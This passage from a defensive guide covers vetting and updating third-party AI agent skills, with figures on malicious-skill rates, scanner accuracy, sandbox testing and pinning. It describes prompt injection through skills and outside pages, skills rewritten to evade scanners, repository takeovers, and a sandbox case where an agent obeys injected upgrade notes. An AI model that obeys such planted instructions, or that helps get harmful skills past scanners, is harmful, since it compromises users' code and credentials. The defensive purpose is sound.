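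Even the high-severity patterns were a poor indicator of malice. The researchers found these patterns, which they said strongly suggested malicious intent, in 5.2% of skills. A month later, in a larger sample from the same two catalogues, the sandbox tests confirmed malice in only 0.16% of skills.

Snyk's scanner found that 17.7% of ClawHub skills read content from third parties, which can expose an agent to prompt injection. Reading that content is often the whole purpose of the skill, so the figure doesn't measure how many skills are harmful. It would include the team's skill that reads a web page every morning.

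Snyk's headline claims "1467 Malicious Payloads" and prompt injection in 36% of skills. But according to the table in the same post, 1,467 skills have at least one security issue, 76 are confirmed malicious, and 2.6% of ClawHub skills contain prompt injection. The post also reports exposed passwords and keys in 10.9% of ClawHub skills, while Beurer-Kellner and colleagues report 0.7%. Both documents give 10.9% for suspicious downloads, so the post probably repeats that figure for passwords and keys by mistake.

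Researchers also define "malicious" differently. ESET included skills that attack corporate networks, although security staff use such tools legitimately to test their own systems. It also included a video-analysis skill whose author could later change the instructions to steal the user's API key, the code that gives access to a paid service. Etteib and colleagues excluded attack tools, which reduced their count from 211 to 131.

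### Where the skills came from

Some marketplaces probably contain more malicious skills than others. ClawHub hosts what publishers upload, while skills.sh mainly links to projects on GitHub. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found scripts in 44.1% of ClawHub skills but only 11.8% to 15.7% of skills from three other sources.

The choice of scanner seems to affect how many skills are flagged even more. Holzbauer and colleagues ran Cisco's scanner on both marketplaces, and it flagged 16.7% of skills on ClawHub and 14.0% on skills.sh. The scanners that the marketplaces themselves use flagged between 3.8% and 41.9%.

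Estimates for ClawHub alone also vary. Unit 42 reports that the antivirus company Bitdefender found malicious content in about 17% of the skills it analysed in the platform's first weeks. The figure was 11.9% for Koi and 1.9% for *ClawdPwned*. Timing may explain part of the difference, because ClawHub was growing quickly and deleting malicious skills.

Deletions can make a marketplace look safer than it was. In their first study, Liu and colleagues left out 7,353 skills, 17.3% of those they had collected, because the repositories no longer existed. They acknowledge that these skills were probably more likely to be malicious than the rest. After the second study, 147 of the 157 confirmed malicious skills disappeared within 30 days of the researchers' reports, so a scan of the same catalogues a month later would have missed nearly all of them.

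Copies can inflate the count of malicious skills. Snyk counted a malicious skill again each time someone republished it under a new name or account, whereas Liu and colleagues merged identical files in their first study. One attacker can therefore account for much of the total. In Liu and colleagues' second study, a single actor was behind 54.1% of the malicious skills.

A rising count of malicious skills may also reflect wider scanning. Between March and May, ESET's count grew from about 600 to over 3,000, while the number of skills it had scanned grew from 60,000 to almost 900,000. The malicious share therefore fell from about 1% to 0.3%.

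### How false alarms inflate the figures

When malicious skills are rare, even a fairly accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of a marketplace's 10,000 skills are malicious, and a scanner catches 90 of them but also flags 10% of the harmless ones. It would flag 1,080 skills, or 10.8% of the marketplace, and only one in twelve of those would be malicious. Cisco's scanner did worse on harmless skills in a test reported in *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), flagging 33 of 60.

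Many of the false alarms come from ordinary behaviour. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), by the maintainers of a library of research skills, describes scanner rules that flag a skill for stealing an API key when it is only using its own. Of 11 skills in the library with a critical finding, 8 list such a key at the top of their instructions. The maintainers are defending their own work, but they also report fixing one genuine problem that a similar rule flagged.

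*SkillsMetric* (2026) scanned 138,133 instruction files and flagged 1.75% of them. When the researchers read the skills with the highest scores, most were legitimate security tools. The scan could also have missed many dangerous skills, because it left out scripts, where much of the malicious code would be.

Scanners also disagree about which skills are dangerous. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared three scanners on 61,990 ClawHub skills and found that they disagreed on 23,702. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of these, but all five flagged only 33. Each scanner may find real problems that the others miss, so disagreement alone doesn't prove that the alarms are false.

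### Checking flagged skills against their projects

The main evidence that false alarms inflate the figures comes from a further test in March 2026 by Holzbauer and colleagues, who suspected that scanners misclassify skills because they check them in isolation. For example, a skill that restarts servers looks alarming by itself but makes sense inside a project for managing servers.

The researchers selected skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own analyser, based on GPT-5.3, rated high risk. They drew a random sample of 3,000 pairs, each consisting of a skill and the GitHub repository that contained it, and could download 2,887 of them. They compared each skill with the project's documentation and code, and assessed whether the project itself looked malicious. Only 15 pairs (0.52%) remained suspicious after these checks.

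This is a share of the flagged pairs, so it does not mean that 0.52% of all skills are malicious. The sample left out ClawHub, the site of ClawHavoc, because skills there have no GitHub repository to compare. To save money, the researchers examined at most three other files per repository and 100 lines of each, so they could have missed harmful code elsewhere.

The researchers had no reliable list of malicious skills to test the method against. Instead, two people examined 18 repositories by hand and judged all of them harmless. A sample that small is still compatible with up to about 15% of the flagged repositories being malicious. An attacker can also build a project to match a malicious skill. FakeGit's operators copied real projects, so their documentation could look right even when the download was malware.

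In their second study, Liu and colleagues ran the flagged skills instead of reading the surrounding projects, and confirmed that 157 of 4,287 (3.7%) were harmful. Together, the two results make it likely that most alarms from these broad scans are false, though not that the share is as high as 99.48%.

The confirmed counts, however, are probably too low. Liu and colleagues never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern, and they limited each run to 60 seconds, so a skill that waited longer to act could have passed. Snyk's researchers did not have time to review everything their scanner flagged. Of the 131 malicious skills that Etteib and colleagues confirmed, 82 posed as harmless, and the other scanners the team tried missed most of those. The true share of malicious skills in the large catalogues may therefore be several times 0.16%, but these gaps don't make a share like 26% plausible.

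### Listings are not installations

All these percentages describe what is in a catalogue, and a listed skill does no harm until someone installs or runs it. A malicious skill with ten users adds as much to the share of malicious listings as one with ten thousand. Xiong and Zhang found that the top 10% of ClawHub skills received 46.93% of all downloads, while 77.86% of skills had no stars and no comments.

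*Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) examined 6,309 listings. It excluded unused skills, because they put no one at risk, and the most popular skills, which already receive the most scrutiny. Its sample therefore represents neither all listings nor typical installations.

Download counts are unreliable and don't measure how many computers attackers compromised, so the share of installations affected remains unknown. Antiy CERT found 60 malicious packages still available on 5 February, with 14,285 downloads between them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also saw malicious skills with many downloads, but warn that publishers can inflate these numbers. Island measured more than 14 million downloads for FakeGit, but that total covers about 200 repositories from the whole operation, not the 800 that posed as skills or MCP servers. Hexnode, another software vendor, notes that the total includes automated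 traffic and should not be read as a number of infections.

The ten-person team's risk could depend far more on where it gets its skills than on the average rate of harmful skills. If it had picked its 12 skills at random from the catalogues in Liu and colleagues' second study, it would have had about a 2% chance of getting at least one confirmed malicious skill. If it had picked them at random from ClawHub at the time of Koi's audit, the chance would have been about 78%.

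People search for a familiar name and tend to pick a skill near the top of the results, which is why the ClawHavoc attackers imitated popular tools and inflated their skills' download counts. Developers who install the first search result may therefore face more risk than if they chose at random, while those who take a skill directly from a well-known project's repository probably face less, provided that nobody has taken over the repository.

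## Vetting a skill before installing it

A developer can avoid part of this risk by checking a skill before installing it. The seven steps are to decide whether the team needs the skill, identify its publisher and source, read its files, list what it needs to access, scan it, try it in a sandbox, and record the decision. No step is reliable on its own, but if the team doesn't need the skill, it can skip the other six. Many of the details come from the review checklist in Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise*.

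### Deciding whether the team needs it

Many published skills make little measurable difference. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 98 public skills for software development. For each skill, an agent attempted ten tasks with and without it, under four combinations of agent software and model. On average, the agent's work passed 76.6% of checks without the skills and 76.9% with them. Four skills helped significantly, two did harm, and 92 had no significant effect. Ten tasks per skill are too few to rule out a small benefit. Some of the six exceptions could also be luck, since 98 tests at the usual 5% threshold can produce about five significant results by chance.

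The most helpful skill led the agent to use a configuration library expected in its tasks. Without the skill, half the runs never added that library. The most harmful skill lowered the pass rate by 17 percentage points, partly because the agent followed the skill's templates instead of the task's explicit instructions.

Another team's recommendation is weak evidence too, because a skill's benefit depends on the setup. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, ran the same skills under nine combinations of model and agent software. On 36.78% of tasks, the skills helped some combinations and hurt others.

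The team should first give its own agent three or four typical tasks without the skill, which might take half an hour. If the results are good enough, the review ends there. If they aren't, the team has to wait until it can use a sandbox to test the agent with the skill, because nobody has checked the skill's contents yet. Better results wouldn't show that the skill is safe, since a malicious skill can do its advertised job well.

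### Identifying the publisher and the source

Some marketplaces, such as skills.sh and SkillsDirectory, mostly link to GitHub repositories, so a skill's marketplace page and its files may have different owners. A developer should follow the link, check that the GitHub account matches the one listed on the project's own website, and see whether the skill fits the rest of the project. These checks take a few minutes and can expose imitations like FakeGit's.

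Vetting a skill can also reveal that its owner has abandoned the source. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills whose listings pointed to seven GitHub repositories that a stranger could have taken over, because the old account names had become available again. One of these skills had 2,032 downloads. The researchers reserved the names to protect users and advised the marketplaces to distribute the skills directly.

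A genuine publisher can still write a vulnerable skill. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill for controlling Roku devices, published by a known OpenClaw maintainer. It performed its stated function, but it could also take commands through Telegram and a local connection. The documentation did not make this clear, and neither route had clear access control.

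A high download count is no substitute for this check. Guo and colleagues report that over 90% of ClawHub's most popular skills failed their audit, although that rate probably reflects the audit's strictness as much as the skills themselves.

### Reading the files and listing what the skill needs

Anthropic advises reading everything in the skill's folder, including reference documents and scripts. The reviewer looks for instructions to ignore safety rules, hide actions from the user or behave differently for certain inputs. The reviewer also checks for passwords or keys in the text. Each script should do what the skill's description promises and nothing more. A plain-text editor is better for reading the files than a formatted preview, which can leave out parts of a file.

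Most skills are quick to read. Koc and colleagues found that, among ClawHub skills the marketplace judged clean, the main instruction file had a median length of 3,955 characters, or about two printed pages. A long script takes more time and needs a reader who knows the programming language. A developer who asks a language model to explain the script should use a model without access to tools, because the skill's text enters the model's prompt and could steer it. A reader can also miss deliberate harm that looks like a careless mistake.

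While reading the skill, the reviewer lists every file, command, credential, MCP server and web address it uses, and compares each with the skill's stated purpose. For example, a release-notes skill needs the list of code changes but not the browser's saved passwords. Anthropic also advises looking at combinations, such as a skill that both reads files and contacts the network.

Web addresses in a skill need the most care, because some skills fetch instructions or programs as well as data. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues) found outside dependencies that could control a skill's behaviour in 2.9% of ClawHub skills and 21% of confirmed malicious ones. In one example, a skill for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, downloaded its own instructions again on every run. A team that finds such a download should reject the skill or replace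 the download with a saved copy it has read.

Finishing the list takes only a few more minutes, and the team can add it to its inventory. Because the list covers only one skill, the reviewer should also compare it with the access that the agent's other skills and servers already provide.

### What scanners do

Scanners use three main methods, and many products combine them.

Pattern matching searches the text and code for known signs of danger, such as a command that downloads and runs a program. It is fast and takes little computing power, but it can't assess whether the command suits the skill's purpose. Reputation lookup compares files and web addresses with records of known malware. The best-known service, VirusTotal, collects results from about 70 antivirus engines and address-checking services. It can detect malware that someone has already reported, but it is poor at judging a new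 instruction in ordinary English.

The third method uses a language model to read the skill and check whether its behaviour matches its description. This can catch harmful instructions written in prose, but the result depends on the model used, and a plausible excuse for the skill's behaviour may mislead it.

*AgentTrap* (2026) compared one scanner of each kind on the same 141 skills:

| Method | Malicious skills flagged, of 91 | Harmless skills flagged, of 50 |
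|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | 31 | 7 |
| Reputation lookup (VirusTotal) | 0 | 0 |
| Review by a language model | 80 | 2 |

The comparison is unfair to reputation lookup because antivirus companies had probably never seen these test skills, and because the language-model reviewer was the benchmark's own. On ClawHub, where attackers had uploaded real malware, VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills the marketplace judged malicious. Nvidia's SkillSpector, which looks for risky instructions and excessive access, flagged only 14 of them. VirusTotal's result was one input to the marketplace's verdict, so its high score is partly circular. Even so, a team that relied on either method alone would probably miss many of the skills the other catches.

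### What marketplaces check by default

Since June 2026, ClawHub has scanned each new skill version with VirusTotal, SkillSpector and its own pattern matching. According to OpenClaw, an AI agent then weighs the results along with the skill's origin and moderation history, and labels the skill clean, suspicious or malicious. SkillSpector's findings do not block a skill by themselves. Each skill also gets a Skill Card listing its publisher, what it can do and what the scan found.

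Even with these verdicts, users still have to review many skills themselves. Of the 67,453 skills in the marketplace's data, 0.3% were labeled malicious and 37.8% suspicious, which Koc and colleagues explain as advice to review the skill before trusting it. For 50 of the 206 skills labeled malicious, none of the three scanners had raised an alarm, and the agent based its verdict on other evidence, such as the skill's origin.

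Anyone can publish a skill on skills.sh by putting it in a GitHub repository. Vercel runs the site, and its *Building a self-driving skills.sh leaderboard* explains that the company has Claude review every skill that people install instead of checking each one by hand. Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh* adds that the security companies Gen, Socket and Snyk also audit the skills. The site shows the audit results before installation and hides skills flagged as malicious from search.

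Anthropic offers a separate scan to companies on its Enterprise plan. According to Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning*, the scan usually takes one to two minutes and ends in a pass, a warning or a block. It is on by default for organisations that had not chosen a setting before 2 October 2026. It does not cover MCP servers or skills already in the organisation, so a company that turns it on still has to check its existing skills.

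### What a scan result is worth

Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 skills and 33 of them are malicious, which is close to the share on ClawHub. A scanner that catches 90% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would catch about 30 malicious skills, miss the other 3, and flag 498 harmless ones. Only roughly 6% of its 528 flags would be correct.

A flag is therefore a reason to read the passage that caused it, though the explanation will usually be innocent. Under these assumptions, a pass is more informative, because it lowers the chance that a skill is malicious from about 1 in 300 to roughly 1 in 3,000.

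The assumed rates are close to the best published results. *SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system, which runs skills in a sandbox, caught 96% of the harmful skills in one standard collection and wrongly flagged 4% of the others. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) tested the same scanner with different language models, using a benchmark introduced in that paper. The scanner caught nearly all malicious skills when it used the strongest models, though false alarms varied widely between models.

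Scanners often do much worse on skills from unfamiliar sources. In *MaliciousSkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 9,740 skills and tested six detectors on sources they had held back. Their best text classifier caught 95.6% of the malicious skills but also flagged 62.4% of the harmless ones. Cisco's scanner flagged only 1.1% of the harmless skills but caught just 2.5% of the malicious ones. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, the same scanner caught 73 of 80 malicious skills. Wang, Liu and colleagues gave it only each skill's main instruction file and counted only its more serious alerts, so a scanner's catch rate can depend heavily on its settings and the test collection.

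Attackers make the 90% even less reliable. Researchers measure a catch rate on a fixed set of malicious skills, most of them not adapted to the scanner being tested. A real attacker can run a publicly available scanner before publishing and change the skill until it passes. Li and colleagues found that several scanners that did well on ordinary collections missed most or all harmful skills that had been rewritten to look different. Judson and Hess (2026) report in *The sorry state of skill distribution* that the security company Trail of Bits got harmful test skills past several leading scanners in June.

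If adapted skills reduced the catch rate in the example from 90% to 25%, about 25 of the 33 malicious skills would pass. Roughly 1 in 380 of the skills that passed would then be malicious, hardly better than the 1 in 300 before the scan. The number of false alarms would stay the same, so the marketplace's staff might not notice the drop.

A clean scan shows that the scanner's current rules found nothing dangerous in the skill. Scanning takes a minute or two and is useful against careless attackers and known malware. After a clean scan, it is reasonable to test the skill in a sandbox, but not to skip reading it or to give it real credentials.

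### Trying it in a sandbox

To test the skill, the team needs a separate virtual machine that contains a copy of a test project, invented data and fake tokens, and that logs every file change and network connection. The developer gives the agent an ordinary task that uses the skill, then checks the log rather than relying on the agent's own account, which may be wrong.

Running the same task without the skill makes the record easier to interpret. If the agent deletes temporary files in both runs, for instance, the skill is probably not the cause. Li and colleagues make this comparison in two environments, one of which also contains a decoy, such as a token the task does not require. They report a violation only if the skill caused a completed action outside its advertised purpose. The two runs also show whether the skill improves the work, which completes the comparison begun in the first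 step.

Sandbox records can make vetting much more accurate. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, a language model that only read the skills caught 54 of 80 malicious ones and wrongly flagged 21 of 60 harmless ones. When it also had sandbox records, it caught 63 and wrongly flagged 5. Koc and colleagues consider sandbox testing the most accurate signal but too expensive to use easily on a whole marketplace. It is easier for a team with 12 skills, which would probably need only an hour or two per skill once the test machine is set up.

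A skill that does nothing harmful in a sandbox test may still be harmful, because the harmful part may need a certain date, file or service that the sandbox lacks. Li and colleagues therefore mark a skill as unresolved when they can't trigger the behaviour they wanted to test. A team can do the same and then decide whether it needs the skill enough to accept the uncertainty.

### Recording the decision

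The record should let a colleague see later what the reviewer approved and why. Anthropic recommends keeping each skill's purpose, owner, version, dependencies and latest test results. The team should add the source, the permitted web addresses, the scan results, any unresolved questions, the reviewer's name and the review date. Anthropic also advises that nobody review a skill they wrote.

Since the skill format doesn't require a version number, the record should include the commit the files came from and a hash of each file. The team can then pin the skill, which means locking the installation to that exact version. All this takes about ten minutes. The approval covers only the recorded files, not later versions or the web pages that the skill reads.

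### Writing, curating or installing

Vetting a skill that contains scripts might take half a day, and ten developers who each install their own skills are unlikely to do it every time. A short internal catalogue of skills the team has already approved saves each developer from repeating the work. For a small team, this can be a folder in its code repository that holds the reviewed copies. Administrators on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans can also provide approved skills to everyone centrally, according to the company's *Skills for organizations, partners, the ecosystem*.

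TechInformed reports that the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend trusted registries for third-party components and lists of approved tools. But a shared registry or list concentrates the risk, because one reviewer's mistake reaches every laptop that uses it. Someone also has to maintain it, or developers will bypass it.

Evidence on how much curation helps is limited. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found no critical problems in the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh, but many in their scan of all ClawHub skills. They caution that this compares one site's most popular skills with every skill on the other.

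Writing a skill in-house avoids relying on an unknown publisher. It works well for short skills that explain the team's own conventions, which no outsider could have written. The author can still make a mistake, such as letting a token appear in a log, so a colleague should review the skill and try it in the sandbox. The team must also maintain the skill. If it connects to a complicated outside service, this may take more work than reviewing a published skill, especially one from the service's maker.

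An open marketplace offers by far the largest choice, and installing from it takes seconds. Its screening is mostly automatic and can't account for the credentials and other skills on the team's laptops. The ten-person team could use marketplaces to find skills but let developers install them only from the catalogue.

### One of the team's skills

Suppose the team now reviews its web page skill as if it were new. Every morning, the skill checks a public page that lists new releases of code packages and posts a summary in the team chat. Without the skill, the agent lists the same releases but does not mention which of the team's projects use them, so the skill adds something.

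The skill's publisher is a developer whose GitHub repository matches the marketplace listing and contains several similar skills. The folder has no scripts, and its instructions fill a page and a half. One sentence tells the agent to follow any upgrade notes on a web page that belongs to someone else. The author probably meant to be helpful, but the sentence lets the page's owner give the agent instructions.

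The reviewer then lists what the skill needs: one web address, the projects' package lists and permission to post in one chat channel. It does not need the code host's token or the ability to edit files. One scanner passes the skill, and a second warns that it reads outside content, which the team already knew.

In the sandbox, the developer uses a saved copy of the page and a fake chat service. With the skill, the agent posts the summary but also changes a package version in the test project, following a recommendation in a note on the page. The agent makes no changes when the developer runs it without the skill.

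The team judges the skill vulnerable rather than malicious and rejects the published version. One developer writes a shorter replacement that only reports new releases and tells the agent to treat the page as information, and a colleague reviews it. Because such an instruction can't reliably stop prompt injection, the team also runs the morning summary in a separate session that can't edit files and has no code-host token. The team adds the new skill to the catalogue with its file hashes, the permitted address and the reason for rejecting the original.

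## Managing changes to skills already approved

The file hashes in the team's catalogue identify exactly what a reviewer approved. An approved skill can still change if its author revises it, someone else gains control of its repository, or an outside page it relies on changes. The team can guard against revisions and takeovers by controlling which files reach its laptops. That control doesn't help when an outside page changes, because the skill's files stay the same.

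### Revisions by the author

The best-known early case involved an MCP server rather than a skill. In September 2025, Koi reported on postmark-mcp, which let agents send email through the Postmark delivery service. Someone with no connection to Postmark had published it on npm. The first 15 versions worked as described, but the next, 1.0.16, added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the publisher controlled.

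A careful reviewer would rightly have approved version 1.0.15. The next version harmed users who installed it without checking what had changed, or whose software downloaded it automatically. The vendor Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were affected, but it based this figure on download counts and a guess about how many downloads were in real use. The publisher soon deleted the package from npm. That stopped new installations but not the copies already running, so users had to remove the server themselves and replace any passwords or keys they had sent by email.

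Some publishers plan from the start to make a harmless skill malicious later. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* describes look-alike skills that stayed harmless until they had built up downloads.

A well-intentioned change to a skill can also make its approval outdated. Suppose a developer updates the team's release-notes skill to read deployment logs, because some users want deployment dates in their notes. The agent now puts the logs' contents, possibly including access tokens, into its prompt. The team's reviewer never approved that access.

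### Takeovers of the repository

When a developer installs a skill through skills.sh, the files come straight from GitHub, so whoever controls the repository at the time decides what the developer gets. Control can pass to someone else when a thief steals the account's password or a tired maintainer hands the project to a volunteer nobody knows well. It can also pass when an owner renames the account, because the old name may become available to anyone while marketplaces still link to the old address. GitHub retires the names of repositories above a certain number of downloads, which protects only popular projects.

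In March 2026, Holzbauer and colleagues traced 121 skills to seven abandoned repositories that a stranger could have taken over because the accounts hosting them had been renamed. They did not show that anyone had done so. Skills.sh listed 77 of the skills and SkillsDirectory listed 44. Most had few users, with a median of 25 downloads on skills.sh. The true number of affected skills was probably higher, because the researchers had to register each account name by hand and so tested only repositories with at least five stars.

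The security vendor AIR reports much larger numbers in *Plugin4Shell*, published in September 2026, with 925 skills already in use hijacked through repository takeovers and 134,000 agents affected. AIR sells protection against this kind of attack and is the only source for both figures. "Affected" presumably means that an agent had one of the skills installed, not that anything was stolen. The gap between 121 and 925 could come from the earlier study's five-star limit, the growth of the marketplaces since March, or a broader definition.

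ClawHub stores and delivers its own copies of skills, so a renamed GitHub account does not change what ClawHub users receive. Holzbauer and colleagues called for this kind of direct distribution, along with snapshots that nobody can alter after publication and stronger checks on who is publishing.

A link is a poor record of what the team installed, even when no attacker is involved. The same researchers found that marketplaces still listed 21,800 skills that were no longer in the linked repositories. If the team had installed one of these and kept only the link, it could not later check what the skill had told the agent to do.

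### Changes to outside pages

In June 2026, the company AIR published an experiment in which a skill's effect changed completely while its files stayed the same. The Hacker News (2026) reports that AIR built a skill for making landing pages with Google's design tool Stitch. AIR got it accepted into a GitHub collection of 156 skills with about 36,000 stars, so the skill appeared to share the collection's popularity. AIR then advertised it on Instagram to marketers and designers.

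For setup, the skill sent the agent to a documentation page on a website AIR owned. The page showed Google's real instructions at first, and every scanner AIR tried passed the skill. Once people had installed it, AIR changed the page so that agents would download and run a script. The script only sent AIR the user's email address, which AIR used to count the agents it had reached. It reported about 26,000, some on corporate accounts.

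The Hacker News notes that these figures come from AIR alone and that the company was launching its own managed marketplace. The method is better supported than the figures, because the scanners do inspect only the submitted files. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) found the submission, its review and the skill file in GitHub's public record. The file was still online three months after AIR's report. A reviewer who followed the link in the first weeks would have seen correct instructions. The warning sign was the address, which did not belong to Google. A reviewer could have caught this by looking up Stitch's official site.

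Pages can also turn harmful without the skill's author intending it. Authors often put made-up web addresses in their examples, and someone else can register them later. Ahmed (2026), in *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams*, reports that Manifold Security, a vendor, found such addresses in 349 skills and 359,000 files on GitHub. An agent doesn't necessarily visit an address that appears in a skill's example, so the number of agents at risk may be much smaller. Authors can avoid the problem by using example.com, which nobody can register because it is reserved for documentation.

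The scam redirects were also cloaked, so only some visitors saw them. Downloading each approved page every night and comparing it with the version the reviewer read can still catch a rewritten setup guide, but a cloaked site may send the checking program the original page and the agent a different one.

A better solution for instructions is to replace the link with a saved copy during vetting and record the copy's hash with the others. This doesn't work when a skill is meant to read new content, such as the page of package releases that the team's agent checks every morning. Any approval of that page's contents would be out of date within a day, so the team relies on the restricted session in which the agent reads it.

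### How skills change in ordinary use

Most changes the team meets will be routine edits. In the skill histories that Huang and colleagues traced, which run from 1 September 2025 to 23 April 2026, most changes came within a week of the previous one. In *Agent Skill Evolution*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed 3,159 skills with at least two versions and found a median of under three days between versions.

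The two studies agree less on when changes happen. In the smaller study, 66% of revisions came more than a week after the first version, whereas Huang and colleagues suggest that skills settle soon after release. Edits may come in bursts throughout a skill's life, for example whenever the software it describes changes. In Wang and colleagues' hand-labeled sample of 120 revisions, 20% followed a change in code or tools. Huang and colleagues found that the 4% of skills with more than 20 changes were mostly packages with extra documents, scripts or material tied to one project.

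Many of the edits are short but change what the agent should do. Wang and colleagues compared the first and last versions of 2,608 skills and found that the typical skill had grown by only 18 words, yet 55% had gained or lost at least one rule or step in a procedure. Another 19% had changed only in their examples or code, and 14% only in explanatory prose. The 55% may be too low, because the researchers' classifier missed most "must" or "never" rules when checked against hand-labelled lines.

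To measure the effect of such edits, the researchers took rules that maintainers had added to skills, each naming a particular command, file or other identifier, and built 80 tasks in which those rules applied. Four agents attempted the tasks in a sandbox, once with the old skill and once with the new one. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the required action in 62% of tasks with the old skill and 81% with the new one. For an agent using Devstral Small, a coding model, the rate rose from 44% to 80%.

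Those agents were given the skill's full text. When they could choose whether to open the skill, the average gain fell by about half, although Sonnet's did not shrink. The tasks also required the new rule, so the effect on everyday work would be smaller. All the rules were legitimate, but there is no obvious reason an agent would follow a harmful line less readily than a useful one of the same form. Even short edits therefore need review.

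Accepting a revision without reading it is risky even when the revision is meant to improve security. Huang and colleagues scanned 876 security changes, and few reduced the number of serious findings. The number rose after 12.5% of the changes with Cisco's scanner and 7.3% with Snyk's. Some of these increases may be false alarms caused by the fix itself, because scanners can flag a skill that quotes a malicious phrase to warn the agent against it.

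### What a pin, a hash and a signature guarantee

A pin stops an installation from updating automatically, but how well it protects the installation depends on whether it specifies a version label or a commit identifier. A publisher can often attach a version label such as "2.1" to different files later. A commit identifier is safer because Git, the system that records the changes, calculates it from the files and their history, so altered files get a different identifier. The agent software still has to check that it received the commit it requested. AIR reported in September that four major coding agents had failed to do this.

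A file's hash changes if anyone changes a single character. By comparing hashes with the approved ones, the team can confirm that the files on a laptop are the ones the reviewer read, wherever they came from. The comparison also exposes edits made on the laptop by a colleague or by the agent, which can often write to the folder that holds its own skills. It works only if someone runs it and the list of approved hashes is stored where the agent can't change it.

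A signature also shows who approved the files. The publisher signs the files' hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly those files. If a stranger takes over the repository, their new versions will fail the check as long as the team saved the public key beforehand and the stranger did not steal the secret key. The skill format does not require signatures, so the team can't count on having them.

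| What happens | Pin to a commit | Hash of every file | Publisher's signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author publishes a harmful revision | The old version stays | The new files don't match | Valid, since the author signed it |
| A stranger takes over the repository | The old version stays, if the agent software checks what it receives | The new files don't match | Invalid, unless the stranger has the key |
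| Someone edits the copy on a laptop | No effect | The edited file doesn't match | Invalid, if someone checks again |
| An outside page changes | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| The approved version was already harmful | No effect | No effect | No effect |

The publisher of postmark-mcp could have signed version 1.0.16 with the same key as the previous 15 versions. AIR's landing-page skill would have passed all three checks every day, even after the company changed the page.

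The checks also don't detect changes outside the skill's files. If a script in the skill installs the newest version of a code package each time it runs, the package can change while the script's hash stays the same, so the team has to pin the package as well. A new model may also follow the same approved instruction differently, and no fingerprint of the skill would show the difference.

### Choosing an update policy

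With automatic updates, the team gets every revision soon after the author publishes it, including fixes and attacks, without anyone on the team doing or deciding anything. This can be reasonable for skills from the agent's supplier, because the team already depends on that company for the agent software. It is a poor choice for other skills, because a careful first review then protects the team only until the next revision.

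The alternative is to pin each skill to its approved version and review the changes before updating. A comparison tool shows which lines the author added and removed, so the reviewer can check those against the list of files, commands, credentials and addresses from the first review instead of repeating the whole vetting process. The comparison should cover the whole folder, because Wang and colleagues found that authors who revise a skill's main file often change its scripts and reference documents in the same commit.

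Any new command, web address, credential or package should lead to another sandbox test. Huang and colleagues recommend testing skills the way programmers test code after a change, by repeating the same tasks and comparing the results. The team can reuse the tasks from the first review, run them with the old and new versions, and check the log for actions that only the new version causes.

If the team waits a set time before installing a new version, other users and security companies have a chance to find problems first. This adds some protection with almost no effort. Koi reported on postmark-mcp about a week after version 1.0.16 appeared, so a seven-day wait might have ended just too early, while a 14-day wait would have been enough. The wait has to start again with each version, because a publisher can keep a skill harmless for months before making it malicious. Waiting also helps only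 if someone else checks the new version. For an obscure skill with 25 downloads, two weeks without a reported problem may mean only that nobody has read the code.

The team can also keep its own copy of every approved skill and let the laptops install only from those copies. If someone takes over or deletes the original repository, the copies stay the same until somebody imports a new version. Pinning a skill to a commit in the original repository gives weaker protection, because that commit may be gone when a developer sets up a new laptop. But internal copies get no updates unless somebody checks for them, and after a few months everyone may assume that a colleague is doing so.

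These methods work well together. The ten-person team already keeps approved skills in a folder in its code repository. It could require a second developer to approve each change to that folder, check each laptop's files against the recorded hashes every week, and wait 14 days before importing an ordinary revision. One named person would check the 12 original repositories for changes.

### The objection that pinning blocks fixes

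A developer might object that pinning helps attackers by delaying security fixes. If an author discovers that a skill writes tokens to a log and fixes it the same day, users with automatic updates get the fix by evening, while a team that pinned the skill keeps leaking tokens for a month.

A frozen skill can also go out of date as the software it describes changes. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) compared sets of skills for 57 software projects with later releases of the same software, 105 releases in all. Every release made some of the instructions wrong, with a median of 92 outdated lines per set, and nothing warned the agent or its user. These results may not be typical, because the researchers selected the releases and the skills described the details of one version of a program. A skill about writing style would last much longer, but a team that pins a skill for using its code host should expect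 it to go out of date.

Agents cannot yet reliably update a frozen skill. In the same test, six leading models received the old skills and the official record of changes to the software. They scored between 29.9% and 69.7% on a measure that rewards changing outdated lines and penalises changing others. The models missed some files altogether, and broader edits tended to alter lines that were still correct.

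The objection is strongest when a known flaw is already exposing the team. Then someone should skip the 14-day wait and review the fix the same day. If nobody has time, the team can switch the skill off until someone does. Ten developers can easily write release notes by hand for a week, but they might not be able to work without the agent itself. The team can also copy only the corrected lines into its internal version and leave the rest of the revision for later.

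For routine revisions, the evidence favours keeping a skill pinned to its approved version. Huang and colleagues found that few changes had a security purpose, and most of those did not reduce the number of serious scanner findings. Such counts are a crude measure, but a team that takes ordinary updates two weeks late probably loses little security, and it avoids running instructions that no one on the team has read.

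### Estimating the review load

Reviewing every change is realistic only if there aren't too many. The skills that Huang and colleagues studied averaged about nine commits each in a little under eight months. At that rate, the team's 12 skills would produce roughly 107 commits over the same period.

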